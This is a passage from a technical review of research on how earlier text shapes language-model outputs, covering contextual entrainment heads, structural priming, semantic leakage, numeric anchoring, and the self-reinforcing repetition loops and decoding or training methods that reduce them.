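In the earlier example about the capital of Nigeria, switching off the 36 heads moved "Berlin" from second place to 53rd and "Moscow" from fourth to 68th. Across all the test questions about capitals, a related context had raised the wrong capital's average rank from 1,757 to 38, and switching off the heads lowered it to 1,290. The correct capital ranked first in every condition, so neither the context nor the heads affected whether the model's top answer was right.

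Niu and colleagues describe the result of switching off the heads as close to what the model would do with no context. For some relations, however, the gap between the correct and wrong answers becomes much larger than it is with no context. For the colors of the insides of fruit, the gap was about 2.4 without context and 1.0 with it, but 11.2 with the heads switched off. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the search can also select heads that support a wrong color for reasons unrelated to the context.

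To look for side effects, the researchers switched off the 36 heads for capitals and tested the model on other tasks. Average accuracy on ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.3% to 55.5%, though accuracy on virology fell by 4.9 points. Scores on spelling correction, translation and arithmetic changed by a few points at most. Scores on questions about other facts changed more. The share of questions where the model ranked the correct token first fell from 72.0% to 54.5% for the countries of landmarks and rose from 37.0% to 60.3% for the languages of countries.

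Niu and colleagues consider first-place accuracy unreliable because a question can have several right answers. For example, apples can be red or green. This argument is weaker for landmarks, since most are in only one country, so their preferred scores may understate the side effects.

### One set of heads or many

Each relation produced a different set of heads, so Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to relations. But switching off the heads for capitals also reduced the effect for every other relation they tested, though usually by less than switching off that relation's own heads did.

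Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, repeated the search in the same model on 19 types of relation, such as animals and their categories or tasks and their tools. They took the 80 highest-ranked heads from each search and from one search on a mixture of all types. To compare the sets, they switched off the heads in each one and calculated the restored gap as a fraction of the gap that the context had removed, so a score of 1 means full restoration.

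The mixed set scored 1.46 on average, slightly above the 1.40 for heads chosen separately for each type. Random heads scored about zero or less. Scores above 1 are the same overshoot as in the fruit example. These scores all come from the three quarters of test prompts where the context had clearly reduced the gap, so they don't describe cases where the context was harmless or helpful.

The mixed set shared an average of 33 heads with each separate set, where chance would give about 6. Zheng and Shi point out that 75 of its 80 heads appeared in at least one separate set, but this is weaker evidence, because 19 random selections of 80 heads would cover about 63 of them. The mixed set also did less damage to the model's answers to ordinary questions without a distracting context, probably because a search on a single relation tends to include heads the model needs to answer questions about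 that relation.

These results suggest that the different types of relation share a core set of heads, and that each type also uses some additional heads. Zheng and Shi found a similar pattern in two other models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### From single tokens to whole sentences

Small changes in the probability of each token can add up over a sentence. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much more likely a model is to output a whole sentence when that sentence is already in its context. They tested 26 models from seven families. A typical prompt contained "Paris is part of France." followed by "Which country is Tokyo in?", and they computed the probability that the model would answer with the sentence about Paris.

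The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer sentences almost always have lower ones. To compare sentences of different lengths, Liu and Chu used the average change in log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left[\log p(y_i \mid c, q, y_{<i}) - \log p(y_i \mid q, y_{<i})\right]$$

Here *c* is the context, *q* is the question, $y_1$ to $y_L$ are the tokens of the repeated sentence, and $y_{<i}$ are its tokens before position *i*.

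The average across six models was 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely and a ten-token sentence nearly 600 million times as likely. But a sentence with an original probability of one in a quadrillion would still appear less than once in a million answers.

The measure includes more than contextual entrainment in the narrow sense. When the model scores "France", its input already contains "Paris is part of" twice, and a repeated phrase is a strong cue to continue in the same way. A random word has no such cue, so the two studies' figures don't estimate the same quantity.

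The sentence effect declined with model size in the four model families that Liu and Chu compared. For statements of opinion, it fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 3.35 in one with 32 billion. But false statements about the subject of the question had slightly more effect in larger models, whereas Kukreja and colleagues found a fourfold decline for the same kind of statement. The results may conflict because the studies measured different things. Kukreja and colleagues scored only the false answer, while Liu and Chu scored whole sentences such as "Tokyo is part of France", in which most tokens are not false. A larger model could be more likely to repeat "Tokyo is part of" and still avoid "France".

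The contexts also changed the models' written answers. Across six models, accuracy fell from 74.1% without a context to 55.9% when the context was a true sentence about something else, and to 46.5% when it was a false sentence about the subject of the question. Accuracy fell much less for the models tuned to follow instructions than for the untuned ones.

### Comparing the head counts

Liu and Chu searched for heads separately for 16 relations and then kept those that at least 8 of the searches had selected. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of each model. The percentages in the three studies look similar, but they depend on different choices:

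| Study | Measure | Heads switched off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Logit gap between two tokens | About 3–10%, a separate set for each relation | Gap for capitals rose from 7.7 to 13.2 |
| Zheng and Shi | The same gap | 80 of 1,024 (7.8%), one set for all relations | 1.46 times the lost gap restored |
| Liu and Chu | Mean log-probability per token | 2–4%, one set for all relations | Effect fell from 2.02 to 1.11 |

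The number of heads Niu and colleagues found depends on the penalty they set for switching heads off. Zheng and Shi chose 80 heads after comparing several set sizes. Liu and Chu would have found fewer shared heads with a stricter rule than 8 out of 16. None of these counts shows that a model has a definite number of entrainment heads.

Switching off each relation's own heads reduced the sentence effect to 0.05, almost zero, but it also lowered accuracy on questions without a context by 6.8 percentage points. Switching off the shared heads lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, and switching off an equal number of random heads lowered it by 4.1. Liu and Chu conclude that the shared heads can be switched off without hurting performance. That is roughly true of the instruction-tuned models, but untuned Gemma-2-9B lost 8.7 points.

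Switching off the shared heads also restored less accuracy than the drop in the effect might suggest. In this test, a true but irrelevant sentence had lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%, and switching off the heads raised it only to 64.5%. Untuned Gemma's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 7.8% with the sentence in front and recovered only to 9.3%, even though the tendency to repeat the sentence had fallen by half. Either the remaining tendency is enough to cause most of the errors, or the sentence lowers accuracy mainly in some other way.

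### Is the effect mechanical?

Niu and colleagues call contextual entrainment "mechanistic" because it happens even with random words. Their baseline was a question with no text in front of it, so an odd opening word might have raised the probability of all the unlikely tokens just by making the model less certain. This effect seems too small to explain the result, because the total probability of tokens other than the correct one rose only from about 0.62 to 0.66, an increase of 6%, while the random word became ten times as likely. Tracking "Promotion" after a different random word would be a stricter test.

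The rise therefore doesn't require relevance, but its size depends on meaning. The false statement "Japan is in Africa" has more effect than the true statement "Japan is in Asia", although they have the same form and length. In GPT-2 XL, the logit rose by 1.44 for a random word and by 4.59 for a word from an irrelevant sentence. This difference is harder to interpret because the word from the sentence also came at the end of a statement, as the answer to the question would.

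Church found that words tend to recur within a document, so the result with the random word doesn't show that the model copies without regard to what is likely. The experiment can't distinguish a fixed tendency to copy from a learned estimate of how often words recur, and in a trained model the two may be the same thing.

There is better evidence that copying doesn't need a repeated phrase. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current phrase and copy what followed it. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed the matching phrase from its prompts but kept the word to be copied in the same position. Copying became weaker but continued. The same heads could also use a matching phrase when there was one, so copying with and without a matching phrase need not involve separate parts of the model.

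Kukreja and colleagues also offer an explanation for why the correct token loses probability to words outside the context. They looked for attention heads that attended to an irrelevant sentence while giving less support to the correct answer. None of the 20 highest-scoring heads was in the set that Niu and colleagues had found. The researchers split each head's output into the part that came from the irrelevant sentence and the part that came from the rest of the prompt. The first part increased support for the distracting word but barely affected support for the correct one. The correct answer lost support because the heads took less from the question.

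Switching these attention heads off would also remove the useful information they carry from the question, so Kukreja and colleagues instead blocked about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added context when the model produces its answer. In four tests of arithmetic and reading with distracting text, this recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. Someone has to specify which part of the prompt to block, because the method can't determine what is relevant.

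## Carry-over of grammar, meaning and numbers

Earlier text can influence a model's answer even if the answer repeats none of its words. The model may reuse the grammar of an earlier sentence with new words, pick a topic related to something in the prompt, or shift an estimate towards a number it has just read.

### Structural priming

English has two common ways to describe giving something to someone, which linguists call datives. "The girl gave the boy the ball" is the double-object form, and "The girl gave the ball to the boy" is the prepositional form. People tend to reuse whichever form they have just heard or read, an effect psychologists call structural priming.

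Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, tested for it in eight models, namely GPT-2 large and seven models with about 7 billion parameters. They compared the log-probability of a target sentence after a prime in the same form with its log-probability after a prime in the other form:

$$\text{PE}(X) = \log P(T_X \mid P_X) - \log P(T_X \mid P_Y)$$

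Here $T_X$ is a target in form *X*, $P_X$ is a prime in the same form, and $P_Y$ is a prime in the other form. A positive value means that the matching prime made the target more likely. In this example, the numbers are invented and the primes are the two sentences about the girl:

| Target | After the double-object prime | After the prepositional prime | Priming effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baker gave the lady the cake | −30.0 | −30.8 | 0.8 |
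| The baker gave the cake to the lady | −28.3 | −28.5 | −0.2 |

The matching prime makes the first target about 2.2 times as likely ($e^{0.8}$) but makes the second slightly less likely. One reason for this kind of difference is that both targets start with "The baker gave the". Suppose the log-probability of these four words is 0.5 higher after the double-object prime. This adds 0.5 to the first effect and subtracts 0.5 from the second, even though the targets are still identical at that point. The remaining words contribute 0.3 to each effect, so the priming is equal once the sentences diverge.

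Jumelet and colleagues found a similar imbalance in real models, even when the prime and target had no words in common. In Llama 2, the effect was much larger for double-object targets than for prepositional ones. Across the eight models, only 26% to 38% of sentences showed a positive effect in both directions. GPT-2 large, from 2019, had the smallest imbalance, and the chat version of Llama 2 had the largest. The comparison included only one older model, so it is unclear whether size or training explains the difference. The effects were more balanced when the researchers counted only the words after the two structures diverge.

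Structural priming effects were also stronger and more balanced when the prime and target shared words. A shared noun raised only the probability of that noun, as repetition ordinarily does. A shared verb also raised the probability of the nouns after it, so repeating "gave" seems to make the model predict the same arrangement of giver, gift and recipient. Sharing a preposition such as "to" also had a strong effect, whereas structural priming in people doesn't depend on repeating such words.

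### What models write after a prime

A prime can make a sentence more likely without making the model write it. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, therefore had models complete openings such as "The student sent the". They used seven models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters from the Phi, Gemma, EuroLLM and Qwen families, none of them tuned to follow instructions. A classifier then labeled each completion as prepositional, double-object or neither. These are the average rates across the seven models:

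| Text before the opening | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A sentence in neither form | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| A sentence in the other form | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| A sentence in the same form | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| A sentence in the same form that shares a noun with the opening | 33.3% | 21.2% |

A double-object prime more than doubled the rate of prepositional completions compared with no prime, perhaps because both forms describe a transfer. Comparing the two forms of prime therefore gives the best estimate of the effect of grammar. For prepositional completions, this estimate is about 7 percentage points, whereas comparing a prepositional prime with no prime would have suggested 18.

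By this measure, the matching prime raised prepositional completions by 7.4 percentage points and double-object completions by 4.7. The prepositional form started from a much higher rate, so its relative increase was smaller, at 37% compared with 110% for the double-object form. Its change in log-odds was also smaller (0.41 compared with 0.79), so the rarer double-object form responds more strongly to its prime.

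Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, the inverse frequency effect, in which rarer primes have a stronger influence. One theory is that people adjust their expectations after each sentence in proportion to how surprising it was. A model's weights don't change while it reads a prompt, but its predictions can still shift more after a surprising sentence, because a rare form is better evidence of a writer's habits than a common one. Jumelet and colleagues also found stronger priming after more surprising primes.

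The last row of the table comes from prompts that repeat a noun, like "gave a toy to a man. The man sent the". Repeating the noun more than doubled the rate of double-object completions but had a smaller effect on prepositional ones. It also made the two sentences more coherent as a story, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coherence from that of a repeated word. Completions in the primed form also shared more words with the prime than other completions did, but this overlap doesn't show whether repeating the grammar led to repeating the words or the reverse.

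The evidence is weaker in the sentences that Pucci and colleagues labeled by hand, which were 100 completions per condition from three of the models. An unrelated prepositional prime raised the rate of prepositional completions by an average of 11 points over no prime, compared with 17 points for the same models with automatic labels. The increase was statistically significant only in Phi-2. Double-object completions rose by 1 to 2 points, which was not significant in any of the three models. The effect of the shared noun on double-object completions held up better, with rises of 10 to 14 points, two of them significant.

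### Semantic leakage

Semantic leakage occurs when the meaning of a word in the prompt influences an answer that it should have no bearing on. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues named the effect in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). For example, GPT-4o continued "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver", and "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves".

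They wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control that left out the irrelevant concept, such as "He works as a". Software then compared the meaning of both answers with the concept, which in this example is "yellow". The Leak-Rate is the percentage of pairs in which the answer to the full prompt is closer to the concept than the answer to the control, with ties counted as half. A model without leakage would score 50%.

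All 13 models scored above that, between 61% and 86% depending on the model and the software. The Leak-Rate measures how often the answer moves towards the concept, not how far. A score of 75% could mean that half of the answers clearly moved towards the concept and the rest split evenly by chance. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also compared the answers of one large Llama model. Their judgments gave a rate of 66.7%, somewhat below the 71% to 77% from the software. The software can overcount because, as *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) points out, an answer may mention the concept only to refer back to something in the prompt.

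Findings differ on whether larger models leak more. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* found that leakage tends to increase with size, at least among small models. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) found less leakage of irrelevant emotional language in larger models. In untuned Llama models, it found that semantic leakage also fell with size, from 0.83 to 0.69 on one set of prompts. Findings on instruction tuning differ too. Tuning increased semantic leakage in most of the Llama models that Gonen and colleagues tested, possibly because it rewards specific answers over generic ones, but it reduced emotional leakage in a small Llama model.

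### Numeric anchoring

An anchor is a number that pulls a later estimate towards itself. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described this effect in people. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2023) tested GPT-3 for word priming and anchoring and found only priming.

In the priming test, the prompt contained a word with spaces between its letters and a question about whether the letters could form a word. With four-letter words, GPT-3's average confidence in the correct answer, "yes", was 0.76 after a sentence introducing an associated word, compared with 0.56 after one introducing an unrelated word. The benefit disappeared when the first word appeared without a sentence or question around it.

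In the anchoring test, GPT-3 estimated the length of a random string of 40 to 60 symbols in a piece of code, which it couldn't have memorized. An earlier line of the code set an unrelated variable to a small number (10 to 29) or a large one (71 to 90). The average estimates were almost the same, 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones. When the earlier line gave the length of another string instead, large numbers lowered the average estimate from 45.8 to 42.0, the opposite of anchoring. An earlier study had reported anchoring in GPT-3, so the result may depend on this unusual task.

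Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used more ordinary questions. In one test, they asked whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than an anchor and then asked for an estimate. They repeated this 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and calculated

$$\text{A-Index} = \left|\frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}\right|$$

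If anchors of 500 and 2,500 produced median estimates of 900 and 1,700, the index would be 800/2,000, or 0.4. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers counted a model as anchored on a question if its index exceeded 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant.

In a second test, the anchor was an irrelevant statement such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", followed by a question about the weight of a pelican. Across both tests, the models were anchored on 22% to 61% of questions. The two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest rates, at 22% and 25%, and Huang and colleagues concluded that reasoning offers some protection against anchoring.

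However, GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, was close behind at 27.3%. With 100 questions in total, a gap of two to five points could easily be chance. The larger gaps were with much smaller models, which differ from the reasoning models in many other ways.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) made a closer comparison by pairing each reasoning model with either the same model with reasoning switched off or a related model that doesn't reason. The models chose options on a numbered scale in management scenarios, with and without an anchor. The anchor pulled all seven models' choices towards it by an average of 16% of the scale, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the pull.

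This result is also limited because only five scenarios tested anchoring and the models did a modest amount of reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 reasoning tokens at the highest setting, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 at every setting above zero. Kraishan's evidence is better suited to isolating the effect of reasoning, but neither study shows what much longer reasoning would do. An instruction to restate the numbers in the prompt reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but the average reduction was only 1.5% of the scale and not quite significant.

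Confidence may matter more than reasoning in resisting an anchor. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that models could resist an anchor when they were confident in a wrong answer, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. This fits the arithmetic of logits, since a small change can reorder answers whose logits are close.

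### Is carry-over a reasonable inference?

Some of these shifts may be sensible responses to a hint. If someone asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, 2,500 is probably not an absurd number, and a person with no better information could reasonably guess close to it. Someone who mentions a man's favorite color just before his job may also have a reason for doing so. Gonen and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about whether semantic leakage is surprising, given that models learn associations in training.

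One way to separate inference from bias is to keep the word or number but remove its value as evidence, for example by using a number from a slot machine in a question about pelicans. GPT-4o was anchored on 12.8% of questions with irrelevant numbers, compared with 36.7% when the anchor was part of the question. This suggests that much of the anchoring effect depends on the number's relevance, though the two tests used different criteria. The test with irrelevant numbers also counted any sufficiently large and significant change in the estimate, whether or not it was towards the anchor. Qwen3 met that test's criteria on only 5% of questions, which chance alone could produce.

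In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested semantic leakage with prompts about two different people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. Using two people should have removed the effect if models were inferring Michael's tastes from his own preferences.

The same researchers tested stereotypes about gender. Shopping at a cosmetics store is some evidence that a person is a woman, but walking past one is almost none. Yet the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% when the person walked down a street to 34.8% when the person encountered something associated with women. Across all the male and female stereotypes, the effect of an encounter was 73% as large as that of direct involvement, such as shopping at the store. Most of the shift therefore doesn't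 depend on what the text says about the person.

Idioms provide another check. After a prompt about a woman who "got cold feet" when it was her turn to speak and stayed at home the next day because of an injury, GPT-4o wrote that she had hurt her ankle. The idiom means that she lost her nerve, which gives no reason to choose an ankle.

Even with these controls, the model may be inferring something about the text instead of the person. Neighboring sentences in a document are usually related, so a story that mentions Henry's koalas may well mention them again when describing Michael's dinner. Bringing up koalas could therefore be good prediction when the model is continuing a story, but it is bias if the user wants an answer about Michael alone. When the user only asks for a continuation, it is unclear which they want.

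Earlier text can influence a model's output even when the user explicitly asks that it not. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and told them to write a story without mentioning or hinting at it. In a second reading, the same model had to pick which of two stories went with a given word, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The secret word never appeared in a story, but Claude Opus 4.6 picked correctly 78% of the time and Llama 4 did so 79% of the time. When the secret word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and a bow.

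The score was below 50% for GPT-5.4 (42%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%). A score consistently below chance also indicates an influence, because the stories then resemble the secret less than they would by accident. But the evidence for GPT-5.4 is weaker, because two other models also failed to identify its secrets. Model size mattered in this test too. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the reader was right 84% of the time for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

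When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid anything associated with the secret word, the score fell to 25% for Opus and 9% for GPT-5.4. The models overcorrected. When the word was "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a man who smashed a plate and drove too fast. The instruction made the word harder to identify, but the stories still differed from what the models would have written without a secret word.

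The effect disappeared in short jokes, where the models had few choices to make. Opus wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words.

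## Why repeated text leads to more repetition

Everything a model writes becomes part of its context, so a sentence it has just written can make the same sentence more likely to come next. If the model then repeats the sentence, the context holds two copies and the probability rises again. In an example from *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a model continues an article about a crater on the Moon. After one ordinary sentence, it writes "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", and then only copies of that sentence. People almost never repeat a sentence immediately, and the rate in the Wikipedia articles that the model learned from is about 0.02%.

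### How the probability rises

To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues trained a transformer with 750 million parameters on those articles. They repeated 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens up to 100 times each in the context, and recorded the probability of each token in every copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone.

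After one earlier copy, more than 90% of tokens were more likely than they had been the first time, even in the random strings. The average probability then rose almost steadily with each further copy until it reached a ceiling. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was strongest for sentences that were likely to begin with, whose probability rose faster and reached a higher ceiling than that of the random strings. A system that always picks the most likely token tends to write such sentences, so its output is especially prone to repetition.

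Larger models show the effect too. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* that repeating "Answer is A" raised LLaMA-7B's probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repeats greatly raised the probability of the repeated sentence in all 11 models they tested, which had 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Even random strings approached a probability of 1, unlike in the earlier experiment. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because their models were larger and trained on much more text.

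### The chance of ten repeats in a row

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has written a sentence once and has a 30% chance of repeating it. The chance rises to 50% after the first repeat, then to 65%, and so on up to 98%. The chance of ten repeats in a row is the product

$$0.30 \times 0.50 \times 0.65 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.90 \times 0.93 \times 0.95 \times 0.97 \times 0.98 \approx 0.048$$

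or about 1 in 21. If the chance had stayed at 30%, the result would have been $0.30^{10}$, or about 1 in 170,000.

In this example, a model has only about a 10% chance of completing the first three repeats, but once it has reached the fifth, it has a 76% chance of completing the next five.

This assumes that the system samples its tokens. With greedy decoding, the system instead always picks the most likely token. Once the repeated token is the most likely one at every position in the sentence, the system writes another copy, which usually makes the repeated tokens even more likely. The loop then tends to continue until the text reaches its maximum length.

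### Why models learn this

Repeating just part of a sentence can start the effect. Yan and colleagues kept some tokens the same from one string to the next and replaced the others at random, as in "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red" and "Apple juice is red". Even a single shared token became more likely with each string. When two shared tokens were adjacent, the probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within a few repeats, but it rose to only about 0.2 when other tokens separated them. The distance between separated tokens made little difference. The effect was stronger in larger models.

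The tendency to repeat can be useful when a prompt contains worked examples, because the repeated parts show the model what form its answer should take. On multiple-choice questions, LLaMA-65B still put its probability on the letters A to D after the researchers masked the content of the example questions and options. It did so much less once they also changed the option labels and the word "Answer:". The same tendency can also cause errors. After repetitive examples in which "True" followed "Answer:", the model classified a sentence about falling revenue as positive.

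Training text often repeats words but rarely repeats a sentence over and over. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to be the next word. This extends Church's finding about second mentions to third and later ones. Models may learn this pattern from single words and then apply it to whole sentences.

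Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of training text more directly in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They trained small transformers to find a route through a network of points, with the option of returning to the start at any time. After ordinary training, the probability of returning stayed about the same however often the model had already returned. When one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop, the probability rose towards 1 as a loop continued. So a very small amount of looping text can teach self-reinforcement, at least in this simple task.

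### Copying inside the model

Induction heads, which the section on words in the context mentioned briefly, are the best-understood part of the mechanism. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how they work together with a second kind of attention head in an earlier layer. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat":

1. At each position, the head in the earlier layer copies in information about the previous token. The position of "sat" now also holds the information that "cat" came before it.
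2. At the second "cat", the induction head searches for earlier positions that came after "cat". It finds "sat".
3. The induction head copies information from that position and raises the logit of "sat".
4. Once the model has written "sat", the same steps lead to "on", and then to the rest of the sentence.

The process doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and checking which heads attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's logit. When the context contains several copies of a sequence, several positions match, and the same token follows each of them. This probably helps explain why the probability of another repetition keeps rising as copies accumulate.

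Induction heads form during a short period early in training, just when models suddenly get better at using their context. The evidence that they cause this improvement is direct in small models but mostly correlational in large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had to learn patterns in token sequences from the context alone. With their induction heads switched off, the two smaller models did no better than chance and the largest did much worse than before. Switching off an equal number of other heads had little or no effect.

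The second part of the mechanism involves neurons, which are separate from the attention heads. Each neuron computes one number from the information at a single position, and each layer has thousands of them. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 in total. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) looked for neurons that become more active when the model starts repeating itself. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from the model and compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average in the 30 tokens after. They call the neurons with the largest increases repetition neurons, and found most of them in later layers.

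Some neurons become more active as text repeats, but this increase could be a result of the repetition instead of a cause. In *Repetition Neurons* (2024), Hiraoka and Inui therefore activated such neurons artificially in texts without repetition. This caused more repetition than activating random neurons did. But activating random neurons also caused many loops, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the model in general.

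### Switching off heads and neurons

Doan and colleagues then switched off both components in Llama-3.1-8B, separately and together, to measure how much the model's learning from examples depends on them. The prompt contained ten labeled examples, which either followed a pattern, such as "X H X H", or were letters or words without one. The model had to label a new item. The table gives the drop in recall, the share of patterned items the model labeled correctly, across five versions of the task.

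| Switched off | Fall in recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers | 2–7 |
| 250 repetition neurons in the last layers | 38–68 |
| 31 induction heads (3% of all heads) | 53–77 |
| The induction heads and the late neurons together | More than 90 in three of the five tasks |
| Random heads and random neurons together | About 0 |

These drops may overstate the damage to pattern recognition. Without the induction heads, recall on items that had no pattern rose by 3 to 38 points. The model may have become more likely to label any item "no pattern", which would raise that recall while lowering the pattern recognition scores.

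Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a repeated structure and then activate the repetition neurons, which strengthen the copying. The joint test doesn't establish this order. If the neurons relied entirely on the heads to activate them, switching off both should have had little more effect than switching off the heads alone. The additional loss suggests that the neurons contribute partly independently of those 31 heads. Tracing the signal from the heads to the neurons would be a better test, but the experiment didn't include this.

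The researchers also took 100 texts in which the model had started to loop and switched off components at the point where the repetition began. Switching off repetition neurons in the last layers reduced repetition by up to 40%. Switching off the top 3% of induction heads reduced it sharply, but switching off more heads made it rise again. Switching off random heads also reduced repetition somewhat.

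Removing neurons in the middle layers was the best compromise, because it reduced repetition with little harm to learning from examples. In translation, it changed the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, by −0.8 to +0.2 points. Removing neurons in the late layers lowered the score by 3.6 to 12.0 points.

One intervention may not work for every repetition loop. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared repetition that follows ordinary text with repetition induced by examples in the prompt, and found that different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. Attention heads also contributed differently to the first few repeats than to later ones.

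### Sampling instead of taking the likeliest token

The simplest remedy leaves the model alone and changes how the system picks tokens. A setting called temperature, *T*, divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures give more probability to the top token, and a temperature of 0 by convention means greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, for example, samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9.

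When Xu and colleagues generated text with greedy decoding, 44.2% of its four-word sequences were duplicates. Nucleus sampling reduced this to 1.4%, close to the 1.1% in human-written text.

Sampling gives the model a chance to leave a loop at every token, but the chance shrinks as the loop continues. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.98, the model has an 18% chance of departing from the sentence during the next copy. At 0.999 per token, the chance is only 1%. Sampling can also replace a correct token with a wrong one, which is a particular problem in calculations, where one wrong digit can ruin the result.

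### The repetition penalty

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that the model has already written. In the version that Keskar and colleagues introduced in 2019, the system divides those logits by a number α greater than 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/a_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/a_j}}$$

where $a_i$ is α if token *i* has already appeared in the generated text and 1 if it hasn't. With α at 1.5, a repeated token's logit falls from 6.0 to 4.0, and a new token with a logit of 5.0 overtakes it. The formula works only for positive logits. Dividing a negative logit by 1.5 moves it closer to zero and makes the token more likely, so the system has to multiply in that case.

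The size of the penalty is hard to choose. Loops continue if it is too small, but the text can end too soon if it is too large, because the end-of-text token has not appeared yet and so keeps its full logit. Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, added an adjustment to discourage early endings and applied the penalty only to tokens from the last 100 positions.

On GPT2-XL, greedy decoding scored 27 on MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a set of texts resembles human writing. The ordinary repetition penalty scored 81 and the modified version scored 95, about the same as nucleus sampling. Human raters also preferred the modified version to nucleus sampling in 76% of comparisons, but this evaluation used only 50 samples.

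A repetition penalty doesn't distinguish useless repetition from necessary repetition. A program has to use the same variable names and brackets many times, and each item in a list may have to begin with the same symbol. The penalty makes each correct reuse less likely and can lead the model to invent a new name for an existing variable. Limiting the penalty to recent tokens doesn't help much, since these repeats are often only a few tokens apart. Zhu and colleagues tested only open-ended English text, so they didn't measure how much the penalty harms code or lists.

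### Training on artificial repetitions

DITTO, the method that Xu and colleagues developed, changes the model's weights so that repeating a sentence makes it less likely instead of more. They took a sentence from the training text, repeated it until it filled the model's input, and fine-tuned the model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\left(1 - \left|p_n - \lambda\,p_{n-1}\right|\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the probability of a token in the *n*th repeat, and $p_{n-1}$ is its probability in the copy before. The loss is zero when $p_n$ is exactly λ times $p_{n-1}$. If λ is 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.4 in one copy should have 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the one after. If its probability instead rises from 0.4 to 0.8 in the next copy, the loss is 0.92.

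Half of the training updates used ordinary text, so that the model would still repeat names and set phrases where needed. These are the results with greedy decoding:

| Text | Duplicate four-word sequences | Duplicate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 44.2% | 14.5% |
| Model after DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% |
| Human | 1.1% | 0.01% |

The fine-tuned model also predicted real text slightly better than before. Human raters preferred its greedy output to the ordinary model's in 84% of comparisons. With nucleus sampling, they still preferred its output in 65%, even though sampling alone had removed most of the repetition.

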